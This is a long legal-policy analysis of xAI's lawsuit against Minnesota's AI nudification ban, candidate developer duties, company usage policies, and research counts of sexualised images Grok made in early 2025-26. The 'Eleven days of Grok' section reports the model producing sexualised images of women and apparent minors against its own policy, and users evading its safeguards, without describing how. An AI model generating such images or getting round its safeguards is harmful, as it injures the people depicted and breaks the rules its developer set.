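To get an injunction before trial, xAI had to show that it was likely to win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer irreparable harm, which money could not later make up for. The judge also had to weigh the harm to each side and the public interest.

xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law was due to take effect. Judge Donovan Frank asked the two sides to agree to leave things as they were until he could hold a hearing, but they could not. He denied a restraining order on July 31. Frank (2026), in *Order*, reasoned that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". The state's lawyers later made an awkward comparison for the company. Opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, which had the same starting date, had begun suing before the governor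 signed it, and they got a ruling in July.

Frank heard arguments on August 19 and denied the injunction on September 4. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. His ruling therefore does not mean he thought the law constitutional.

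Recent precedent supported Frank. Many courts presume irreparable harm when a law probably violates the First Amendment, but the state cited *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had made that presumption without separate evidence of harm. xAI had submitted one declaration and a copy of its policy, and the state called xAI's claimed losses financial and unsubstantiated.

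xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to block the law while the appeal went ahead, for the same reasons, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on September 9. The company took that request to the Eighth Circuit. It disputed that it had delayed, and said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

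On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction in its one-sentence order. If the judges followed their rule in *Maixner*, they must have thought xAI would suffer irreparable harm. If they also applied the circuit's usual test for challenges to a state law, they must have thought xAI was likely to win. AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment claims in xAI's complaint. The order therefore suggests that the judges have doubts about the law. But they may have doubted only the law's breadth, and they did not commit themselves or later judges to any reason.

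The order's scope is also uncertain. CBS News and other outlets described the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not extend relief to anyone who has not sued. Another company would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the order.

The order may not fully protect xAI either. The attorney general is the only defendant, and an injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting with them. A woman whose picture somebody nudified with Grok after August 1 could argue that she can still sue. If xAI eventually loses, the state might also seek penalties for pictures users made while the order was in force. The Supreme Court left open in 1982 whether a state can do that.

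Ellison's office said on October 4 that it strongly disagreed with the decision and would keep defending the law. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Frank had earlier paused the state's request to dismiss the case, with both sides' agreement.

### What changed in Grok

xAI told the trial court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A headline in eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* suggests that the company had acted by early September. It is unclear which features it switched off, or whether it restored them after October 2.

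In its main brief, the state mentions an image-editing feature that xAI says it can turn off selectively. The state's lawyers took this as proof that xAI could comply with little difficulty. Whether they are right depends on how selectively xAI can turn the feature off. If it can block only edits that expose more of a real person's body, Minnesotans lose little that is lawful. If it has to turn off photo editing for the whole state, they also lose the ability to restore family photographs, which both sides agree is harmless.

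The law sets a penalty of up to $500,000 per use and gives no defence to a company that tried its best, so switching off the whole feature could be rational. That would support the argument in *Smith v. California* that strict liability leads sellers to withdraw lawful material too. But xAI also had a reason to withdraw more than it needed to, because a visible loss to its users helps its lawsuit. One company's response during a lawsuit is weak evidence of how the industry would behave under a settled law.

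The law was enforceable against xAI for about nine weeks. That is too short to show whether it reduced the number of nudified pictures in Minnesota, especially since users could turn to other services or to models on their own computers.

### How much could the appeal settle?

The Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal without ruling on whether a state may require refusals. It is reviewing the denial of an injunction, so it could base its decision only on xAI's delay and the evidence of harm. It could also hold that xAI failed to compare the law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications, as *Moody* requires. The law would then survive for now, but another company could challenge it as applied to particular images.

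If xAI wins because the law covers consenting adults and swimwear, legislators elsewhere would learn that they need a narrower definition. But they would learn much less about whether a mandate could cover only sexually explicit pictures of real children, for which the government's interest is stronger and *Anderson* already supports punishment. The Minnesota law has no separate clause on children that a court could keep while striking the rest, although a judge could still limit an injunction to pictures of adults.

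A win for the state would have the widest effect if the Eighth Circuit accepted that a generator is only a tool and that rules about its functions do not restrict speech. That argument applies whether or not the person in the picture exists, so a legislature could use it to defend a ban on generators that make sexual images of invented minors, or pictures of almost anything else. Because the ruling would be so broad, there is good reason to expect the judges to look for a narrower one.

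If Minnesota won on any other ground, the ruling would do little to help a state that wanted generators to refuse fully synthetic images. Minnesota justifies its law by the harm to recognisable people who did not consent to the images. An invented child has no reputation or privacy to protect, so the other state would have to rely on obscenity, which Minnesota's law does not require proving, or on the arguments about grooming and enforcement that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002.

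## Which legal duties on developers could survive in court?

Minnesota chose an unusually harsh duty, under which a company may have to pay for each forbidden picture even if it tried to prevent it. Legislators could instead forbid fewer pictures, require reasonable care or reports, regulate training data, or let victims sue afterwards. A duty that depends less on what the finished picture shows is usually easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it also does less to guarantee that a generator will refuse.

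| Duty | Nearest statute or bill | Strongest challenge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every sexual picture of a minor, including invented ones | Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act (federal bill, 2025) | The 2002 decision | Fails for pictures that are not obscene |
| Refuse only obscene pictures and sexual pictures of real children | California's AB 621 (2025), for real people | Filters also block lawful pictures | Survives if the company must be at fault |
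| Take reasonable care in design | Senate draft AI bill (2026) | Vagueness | Survives if it lists concrete steps |
| Keep abuse images out of training data | Texas's training-data offence | Liability for honest mistakes | Survives if it allows for them |
| Test, report or disclose | REPORT Act (2024), California's SB 243 (2025) | Forced searches and compelled speech | Reports and plain figures survive |
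| Pay damages after harm | § 2255, § 2252A(f), DEFIANCE Act (federal bill, 2026) | Proof of knowledge and causation | Survives where a real person was harmed |

### Every sexual picture of a minor

No state appears to have ordered general-purpose generators to refuse every sexual picture of a minor, but a bill in Congress would have a similar effect on realistic ones. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act would remove the defence that no actual minor was used to make the picture, according to NAAG. That defence is the main protection for people charged under the "indistinguishable" clause, which does not require obscenity. Without it, a company that knowingly supplied a realistic explicit scene for a serious film could not avoid conviction by proving that the child was invented. The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026.

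The 2002 decision rejected a flat rule like the one in this clause, and the bill would remove the defence that Congress broadened in 2003 to answer the Court's objections. Supporters could argue that the clause covers only pictures that pass for photographs, and that a filter can apply a flat rule more easily than the obscenity test.

Wyoming has a narrower law that makes it a crime to develop an AI system designed specifically to produce CSAM. An ordinary image generator should fall outside the law because it isn't designed for that purpose. But NAAG also notes that since 2021 Wyoming's CSAM law has covered computer-generated images made without an actual child. If the ban on developing systems uses the same definition, a developer could still challenge it for covering fictional images that are not obscene.

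California's SB 300 would bar companion chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for children, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). Because the bill protects minors as viewers, California could rely on *Paxton* to defend it. *Paxton* does not help a state that wants to stop adults from making pictures of minors.

### Only obscene pictures and pictures of real children

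A state would have a stronger case if it required image generators to refuse only obscene pictures and sexual pictures of real children. It could then defend the ban itself with existing precedents, and most of the argument would be about the requirement's side effects.

California's AB 621 lets victims, including minors, seek up to $250,000 from third parties who knowingly facilitate or aid the distribution of sexually explicit material without consent, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership* (2025). The law does not order anyone to refuse a request, but a company that knowingly keeps supplying sexually explicit pictures of real people without their consent risks liability if a court accepts that delivering a picture to the user counts as distribution.

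Section 1466A's ban on obscene pictures of invented children already applies to companies as well as individuals, if they act knowingly. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, an overview of state laws, lists Texas's SB 20 among the broader bans that may conflict with *Ashcroft* because it covers invented minors. But SB 20 applies only to obscene material, which removes most of that conflict.

A company would object that its filter cannot identify the pictures a jury would find obscene, so it would have to block many lawful ones to be safe. Whether a court accepts this objection depends largely on what the company must know before it is liable.

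### What does the company have to know?

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that a bookseller knew what he was selling, in order to protect the sale of lawful books. The Court reversed the bookseller's conviction and jail sentence even though it assumed his book was obscene. A developer can therefore rely on *Smith* even if every picture the law forbids is unprotected by the First Amendment.

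The Court did not decide in *Smith* how much a seller must know. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), it held that prosecutors must prove that a distributor knew the contents and character of the material, but not that he knew it was legally obscene. An operator therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that it had misjudged community standards, but it could still argue that nobody at the company knew the picture existed.

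A state could not easily distinguish *Smith* by imposing only civil penalties instead of jail, because the Supreme Court relied on *Smith* in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) when it limited civil damages for libel. The state has a better argument that a bookseller only stocks books, while an operator's software makes the pictures. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Court thought it sensible for producers to bear the risk of a mistake about a performer's age, because they meet the performer and can check. That reasoning helps a state somewhat when a user uploads a photograph, since the operator has at least seen a picture of the person, but not when the character is invented and has no age to check.

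It is also unclear when a company "knows" what its software has done. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors sued over fraudulent share advertisements on Facebook. Meta said software had reviewed the advertisements, but the judge replied that Meta could not claim ignorance because it had chosen to use software. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judge for not explaining when a machine knows something, or whether relying on automatic review amounts to deliberately avoiding the truth.

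If a law makes a company liable only when an employee knows about the specific picture, the company will almost never be liable, and it has a reason not to look. If a suspicious score from a filter counts as knowledge, a company with a sensitive filter is more likely to be liable than one with no filter, which again favours the careless company. Legislators could reduce both problems by making a company liable when it consciously ignores a serious risk, or when it fails to fix a specific problem after somebody reports it.

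California's AB 316, another 2025 law, prevents companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. A plaintiff who has to prove knowledge must still do so. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the Eighth Circuit's review of Minnesota's law may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable.

### How many lawful requests would a filter refuse?

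Suppose an image service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the unlawful requests and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest. It stops 950 unlawful requests and misses 50, but it also refuses 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful requests, more than ten for each unlawful one it stops.

The ratio is poor mainly because unlawful requests are rare. On a nudification site where 900,000 of the million requests were unlawful, the same filter would stop 855,000 of them and refuse only 1,000 lawful requests. A court therefore cannot judge a mandate from the filter's accuracy alone. A law that covers both kinds of service may be reasonable for only one of them.

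If a law covers only unlawful pictures, the 9,990 refusals do not by themselves make it overbroad, because they are the filter's mistakes and the law forbids none of those pictures. They matter more under *Smith* and under intermediate scrutiny, where a court also considers lawful speech that a law burdens indirectly. But if the statute requires companies to refuse every sexual picture of an apparent minor, the law itself forbids any lawful pictures that fit that description, and a challenger can count them toward overbreadth.

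The number also does not show how much people lost. If most of the refused requests were for ordinary beach scenes, and users got their pictures by rewording the request, the loss was small. But if 200 came from doctors and memoirists who had no good substitute, a court might care more about those 200 than the other 9,790. The 50 unlawful requests that got through also differ in importance, since one might have produced a picture of a real child that spread around a school.

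Fear of liability affects how strict a company makes its filter. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 99 percent of unlawful requests but wrongly refuse 5 percent of lawful ones. It would stop 40 more unlawful requests and refuse 39,960 more lawful ones, about a thousand for each extra unlawful request. If the company could be fined $500,000 for each missed picture, the maximum in Minnesota, the stricter setting would avoid up to $20 million in penalties. The company would save money by choosing it unless each extra refusal lost more than about $500 in business, which is hard to imagine for a single picture. The company would not count the memoirist's loss, because it does not bear it.

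If the company had to pay only when it was careless, it would not automatically owe anything for the 50 missed pictures, and it would have less reason to choose the stricter setting.

### Reasonable care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty would require an image generator's developer to take reasonable precautions but would not make it liable for every unlawful picture.

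A company would object that it cannot predict what a jury will consider sensible. The jury would see one of the 50 pictures that got through, and perhaps hear from the child in it, but would not hear from any of the 9,990 people whose lawful requests failed. A company that expects juries to judge with hindsight may still block too much.

States will probably cite a case about social media addiction. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a minor, despite the companies' objections under the First Amendment and Section 230. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. An image generator's design is harder to separate from its content, because a missing filter does harm only through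 the pictures it fails to stop. The comparison works better for a rule that applies regardless of what a picture shows, such as a limit on how many photographs an unverified account can upload.

Legislators could answer the vagueness objection by listing the required steps, such as checking uploads against known CSAM and acting promptly on complaints, and by protecting companies that comply. Jess Miers, a specialist in internet law, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately circumvents its reasonable safeguards. A law that protected such companies would have a good chance of surviving, as long as the required steps targeted unlawful images.

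### Abuse images in training data

Rules about training data avoid much of the dispute over whose speech a generated picture is, because they apply before anyone requests a picture. Texas has made it a felony to use a child's image with the intent to train AI to produce CSAM. NAAG describes Texas as the first state to regulate training data expressly. The image could be an innocent school photograph, because the crime depends on intent. The intent requirement makes the law easy to defend in court, but it also excludes the accidental inclusion of CSAM in a dataset, as happened with LAION-5B.

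A state could go further and require developers to check their datasets for CSAM. Developers could hardly claim a First Amendment right to keep CSAM, but they could object to liability for honest mistakes. The simplest digital fingerprints no longer match a known image if a single pixel changes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA tolerates small edits but produces slightly more false matches. If developers were liable for missing one image among five billion, they might discard every picture of a child, including lawful ones, which is the kind of overcaution that concerned the Court in *Smith*. A duty to run the checks and delete the matches would largely avoid this problem.

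Developers may also have to check images their own models generate. A proposed class action filed in 2026 alleges that xAI further trains Grok on abusive images Grok generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Matching against fingerprints of known CSAM would miss most newly generated images, so a developer that reuses outputs would need another way to screen them.

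A model trained only on lawful pictures may still be able to make sexual pictures of children, so a law could also require developers to leave all pornography or all pictures of children out of the training data. But that law would restrict the use of lawful pictures because of what they show, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

### Reports, disclosure and promises about safety

Federal law already requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires them to report more types of offence and keep the data for longer. These duties extend to AI companies. NAAG notes that in 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users had uploaded as prompts to its AI products.

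The law does not require companies to search for CSAM. If it did, a court might treat a company's search of private files as a government search, which generally needs a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, and defendants could try to exclude the evidence. Requiring companies to report only what they find avoids this problem, but it gives some companies a reason not to look.

Congress could ask for better reports instead. NCMEC received about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025 and classed more than 182,000 as actionable, according to NAAG. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026) lists 1.5 million tips for the same year, so the two figures probably measure different things.

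Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI, alleges that police could not act on 90 percent of the company's reports because xAI had left out information about the users. In one case, the firm says, xAI sent only the innocent original photograph, without the generated images or the user's IP address. No court has tested these claims yet. But a rule requiring such details would regulate record-keeping, so the First Amendment would be unlikely to block it.

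Public disclosure is riskier because the First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. California's SB 243 (2025) requires companion chatbot platforms to give the state less contentious information, such as how often they direct users in crisis to help. A similar law requiring developers to report how many requests their image generators refuse would probably survive if it required only figures. A duty to test generators would be harder to carry out because federal CSAM law has no exception for testing.

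A state can also punish a company for false claims about its safeguards. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind X and Grok, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features, failed to disclose known risks and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. The company replied that users had broken its rules and worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened them.

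The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so Oregon's misrepresentation claim is strong if the state can identify specific false promises. Terms of service that forbid abuse may not be enough, because the judge in *Bouck* read Meta's terms as imposing duties on users, not as a promise that Meta would keep scams out. Oregon's unconscionable-practices claim is closer to a refusal mandate, because the state is in effect arguing that nobody may offer such a generator without adequate safeguards.

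### Damages after the harm

Two federal statutes let people sue over CSAM crimes. Section 2255, known as Masha's Law, applies to people who were victims of certain federal crimes as minors. Section 2252A(f) applies to anyone "aggrieved" by a CSAM offence or an offence under § 1466A. Section 2252A(f) could therefore cover an obscene picture of an invented child, but only if the picture harmed a real person, such as a minor who was sent it by an adult.

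The law firm Lieff Cabraser is using Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. § 2255), along with a federal trafficking law and state law, in a proposed class action against xAI and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11 and traded them online. The crimes that allow a suit under § 2255 generally require knowing conduct, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say the companies knew that their models could make such images. A court could still dismiss the claim because knowing what a model can make is different from knowing about a particular image. The claim against xAI is stronger for anything it did after investigators had told it about the abuse.

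Product liability may not require knowledge. In another proposed class action, in San José, four people are suing xAI over sexualised images made with Grok. One of them says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Their legal theories include defective design and negligence. The judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that ruling did not decide whether the theories are sound.

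In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective has to show that a safer one was available. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI released a version with stronger restrictions, found that it was less popular, and removed the restrictions from the next release. If that is true, a safer design already existed. But other companies built the nudification apps on top of Stability AI's open-weight models. A plaintiff would also have to show which model produced the image of her and that the missing restrictions would have prevented it.

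xAI argues that users are responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM, its first case of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. A court could hold both of them responsible, as courts often do when one person misuses something that another has supplied carelessly.

In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images made without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Like the other civil claims, it would do little about pictures of invented children, because it requires a real person who did not consent.

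Liability for damages is easier to defend than a general mandate because it applies only after harm to a real victim, though liability without fault would still be open to challenge under *Smith*.

### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 protects online services only for information that someone else provided. Anyone who helps create that information, even in part, also counts as its provider. This weakens xAI's claim to immunity for Grok's images, even when the user supplied the photograph and the idea.

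No appeals court appears to have ruled on this question for image generators. The nearest trial court decision is again *Bouck*, in which scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate their advertisements. The judge accepted that the tool wrote the words only because the scammers prompted it, but he held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he gave Meta immunity for recommending advertisements that scammers had created themselves. His reasoning in *Bouck* fits an image generator well, since the user may type one sentence and the model makes the whole picture. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the judge dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims, so an appeals court may never review his ruling on Section 230.

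A website operator probably keeps its immunity for users' posts if it adds an AI filter. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a trial court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website keeps this immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate content.

Section 230 also has an exception for federal prosecutions for obscenity or CSAM, though courts have generally not extended it to private lawsuits. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld X's immunity from much of a suit by two victims of CSAM but let them pursue claims that X had failed to report the material promptly, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* (2025). A reporting duty is therefore easier to enforce under Section 230 than a duty to remove users' posts.

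A company that claims Section 230 immunity by arguing that a picture is the user's may weaken its First Amendment claim that the picture is its own speech. In an August follow-up, Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that companies could lose both protections for features that generate new content. A company could reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to make and receive pictures.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

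A December 2025 executive order asked for legislative proposals to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The North Dakota Legislature notes that it made an exception for state child safety laws. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states have continued to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Members of Congress have drafted several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That month the White House was also offering to support federal child-safety and age-verification laws in exchange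 for an override, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). The Senate draft with a duty of care would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

A federal law that overrides only state laws on AI development could remove some of those that are easiest to defend under the First Amendment. Texas's training-data offence and Wyoming's ban on purpose-built systems both regulate how people build models. A state law requiring operators to refuse requests might survive the override, because it concerns how people use a finished service.

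An exception for child safety could save all of these laws, depending on its wording. Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, so a court might decide that none or only part of it qualifies. A state that wants to rely on such an exception would be safer with a separate law about images of minors.

Congress could also replace the state laws with a national refusal mandate. That would spare companies from following different rules in each state, but the mandate would face the same First Amendment limits, since the law the Supreme Court struck down in 2002 was an act of Congress.

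## What do developers refuse on their own, and does it work?

Companies that run image generators already refuse to make many pictures that no legislature could ban. The First Amendment binds governments, so a user whose lawful request is refused has no constitutional claim against the company. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private non-profit that ran New York's public-access television channels had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and the producers sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, reasoning that a private body does not become part of the state by giving others a place to speak. The Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in 2020 to reject a claim by PragerU, a conservative media group, that YouTube had violated the First Amendment by restricting its videos.

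*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes how developers choose for themselves which uses to ban and write the bans into their terms of service or model licences. A company can therefore refuse a request without consulting community standards or asking whether the scene belongs to a serious book, questions that make obscenity law slow and uncertain.

### What the written policies ban

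Five large developers all forbid sexual content that exploits children, but their policies differ on invented children. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the clearest, bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model" and treats anyone under 18 as a minor regardless of local law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated" and separately ban "sexualizing children". They do not mention fiction, but OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) treats fictional stories that put minors in sexual situations as violations.

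Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids "suggestive depictions of minors", and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation. xAI's rules, now published as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), ban "sexualizing or exploiting children" and, separately, undressing real people. None of the three policies specifies whether the child must be real. The most natural reading includes invented children, though a user could dispute it.

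| Developer | Fictional minors | Other sexual content | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexual stories about them | No general ban | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Google | No express rule | Bans pornography | Possible for education, documentary, science, art or public benefit |
| Anthropic | Express ban | Bans all explicit content | None stated for this content |
| SpaceXSI | No express rule | Bans pornographic likenesses of people | None stated for this content |
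| Stability AI | No express rule, but bans "suggestive" depictions of minors | Bans content about sexual acts | None stated for this content |

All five policies prohibit more than the law does. A picture can be "suggestive" or "sexualise" someone without showing the explicit conduct that federal CSAM law requires, and none of the policies is limited to obscene pictures. The bans on fiction also cover written stories, which the government can punish only if they are obscene.

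Obscenity law would consider the literary value of the memoir the artist is drawing about childhood abuse, but Stability AI's policy bans an explicit panel whatever its merit. Google might allow the panel, since its policy says the company "may make exceptions", but she has no right to one. Anthropic's rule would also stop her, although it affects artists less because, according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, Claude does not make photorealistic images.

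A rule about what users may request does not by itself make a model refuse. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* sets a standard for the software itself, stating that Gemini should not generate outputs that exploit or sexualise children. To enforce its rules, OpenAI says it removes CSAM from training data, trains its models to refuse, and compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known CSAM. It also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, to find uncatalogued material. It bans and reports users who try to make or upload CSAM, and concedes that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof".

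### Joint promises

In April 2024 a group of AI companies signed Safety by Design for Generative AI, a set of principles from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI, but not xAI. The principles cover the development, release and maintenance of a model, so they apply to training data as well as filters. Signatories also promised to report on their progress, but they face no penalty if they don't.

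Anthropic published a report a year after it signed the principles. Readers can learn little from it about whether the principles work for image generators, because Claude produced only text at the time. To judge a company like Stability AI, outsiders would need to know what share of forbidden requests its model refused before and after it adopted the principles. Without such figures, they can check whether a company has a policy but not how often the policy fails.

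OpenAI's child safety blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), goes further. It recommends that AI systems refuse prohibited requests, slow down users who keep trying or escalate their cases, and send serious cases to human reviewers. It also recommends that companies bundle reports about the same user and say whether they think a picture is AI-generated, which would address some of the complaints police have made about vague reports. OpenAI drew it up with comments from NCMEC, Thorn and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah.

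The two attorneys general welcomed the blueprint but wrote in its foreword that "the strength of any voluntary framework depends on the specificity of its commitments". The part on refusals is weak by that standard because it sets no target, test or deadline.

The blueprint also calls on legislatures to pass new criminal laws against users and to give legal protection to companies that act in good faith, while it leaves refusal as a "best practice". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that arrangement. But a flexible practice also suits a problem that changes quickly, and the attorneys general themselves warned against "static solutions".

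Some of the proposed criminal laws would conflict with the 2002 decision. OpenAI wants states to ban knowing possession of AI-generated CSAM on the same terms as existing CSAM, and it does not mention obscenity. If the child is invented, a state would need to require that the material be obscene, and since *Anderegg* even that may not be enough to ban possession at home.

OpenAI also asks states to make clear that a user commits a crime by trying to generate CSAM, even if the model refuses. A refused request could then lead to prosecution. This would deter people who keep probing a filter for gaps, which a refusal alone does not do. But filters also block lawful requests, so prosecutors would need more than a log of the refusal to prove that the user intended to make an illegal picture.

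### Eleven days of Grok

xAI had a written ban on sexualising children when Grok began producing such images in large numbers. The chatbot's new image feature launched on X, the social network, on December 29, 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, xAI's founder, shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users soon realised that they could ask it to undress women and children in real photographs. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on January 2 that pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke xAI's own policy.

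The same day, a post from Grok's account blamed "lapses in safeguards", Asianet Newsable reported. The post is poor evidence of what went wrong inside the company because the chatbot wrote it.

The best-known count of sexualised images made by Grok comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The researchers used an AI model to assess whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised, and how old the people in it looked. They then checked the images of children by eye, Red Hot Cyber reported.

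The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 percent, which CCDH scaled up to about three million. It contained 101 that appeared to show children, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338. The first estimate is statistically solid, but the second rests on so few images that sampling error alone gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the researchers checked only images that the software had flagged, they would also have missed any children it mistook for adults.

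Other researchers found a problem of similar size. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, 41 percent of those it considered, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing and about 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. The 2 percent figure is four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexualised.

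None of these figures is a count of crimes. NAAG classes all 23,000 images as CSAM, but a CCDH spokesperson said only that they "appear to depict children", according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Many may not have shown the explicit conduct that federal law requires. CCDH also did not look at the requests or the original photographs, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its count cannot show how many of the children were real, which matters most under the First Amendment. The count is better evidence of how often Grok's output broke xAI's own rule, which applies whether or not the picture is explicit or the child is real.

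### How xAI responded

X first stressed users' responsibility, with a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", TechSpot reported. Around January 9 the company limited the image feature to paying subscribers. That made users easier to identify and probably reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make the same kinds of images.

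On January 14 X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that X promised to refuse newly generated pictures of this kind only where they are illegal, so that part of its voluntary policy depended on local law. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people after the change. CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on January 15.

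California's attorney general had opened an investigation on January 14, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and elsewhere were looking into the images. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23. According to NAAG, their letter asked the company to delete the images, suspend the users who had made them, and ensure that its new safeguards "do not merely place NCII creation behind a paywall". NCII means non-consensual intimate images, of adults as well as children. Minnesota passed its nudification law that May, and Oregon and Virginia sued in November.

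The episode is strong evidence that a written policy can fail badly when a company does not build its product to enforce it. xAI announced a block within about two weeks, which suggests that it could have tried one before the launch. But it had promoted Grok as less restrained than ChatGPT or Gemini, which gave it a commercial reason not to. Stability AI allegedly faced similar commercial pressure when users disliked its more restricted model.

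But one company's failure does not show that voluntary refusals fail everywhere. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. Most generators deliver images privately, so no outsider can draw a similar sample from ChatGPT or Gemini. NAAG notes that OpenAI sent NCMEC roughly 80 times as many reports during part of 2025 as during the same period in 2024. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection, and the reports do not include attempts that OpenAI missed.

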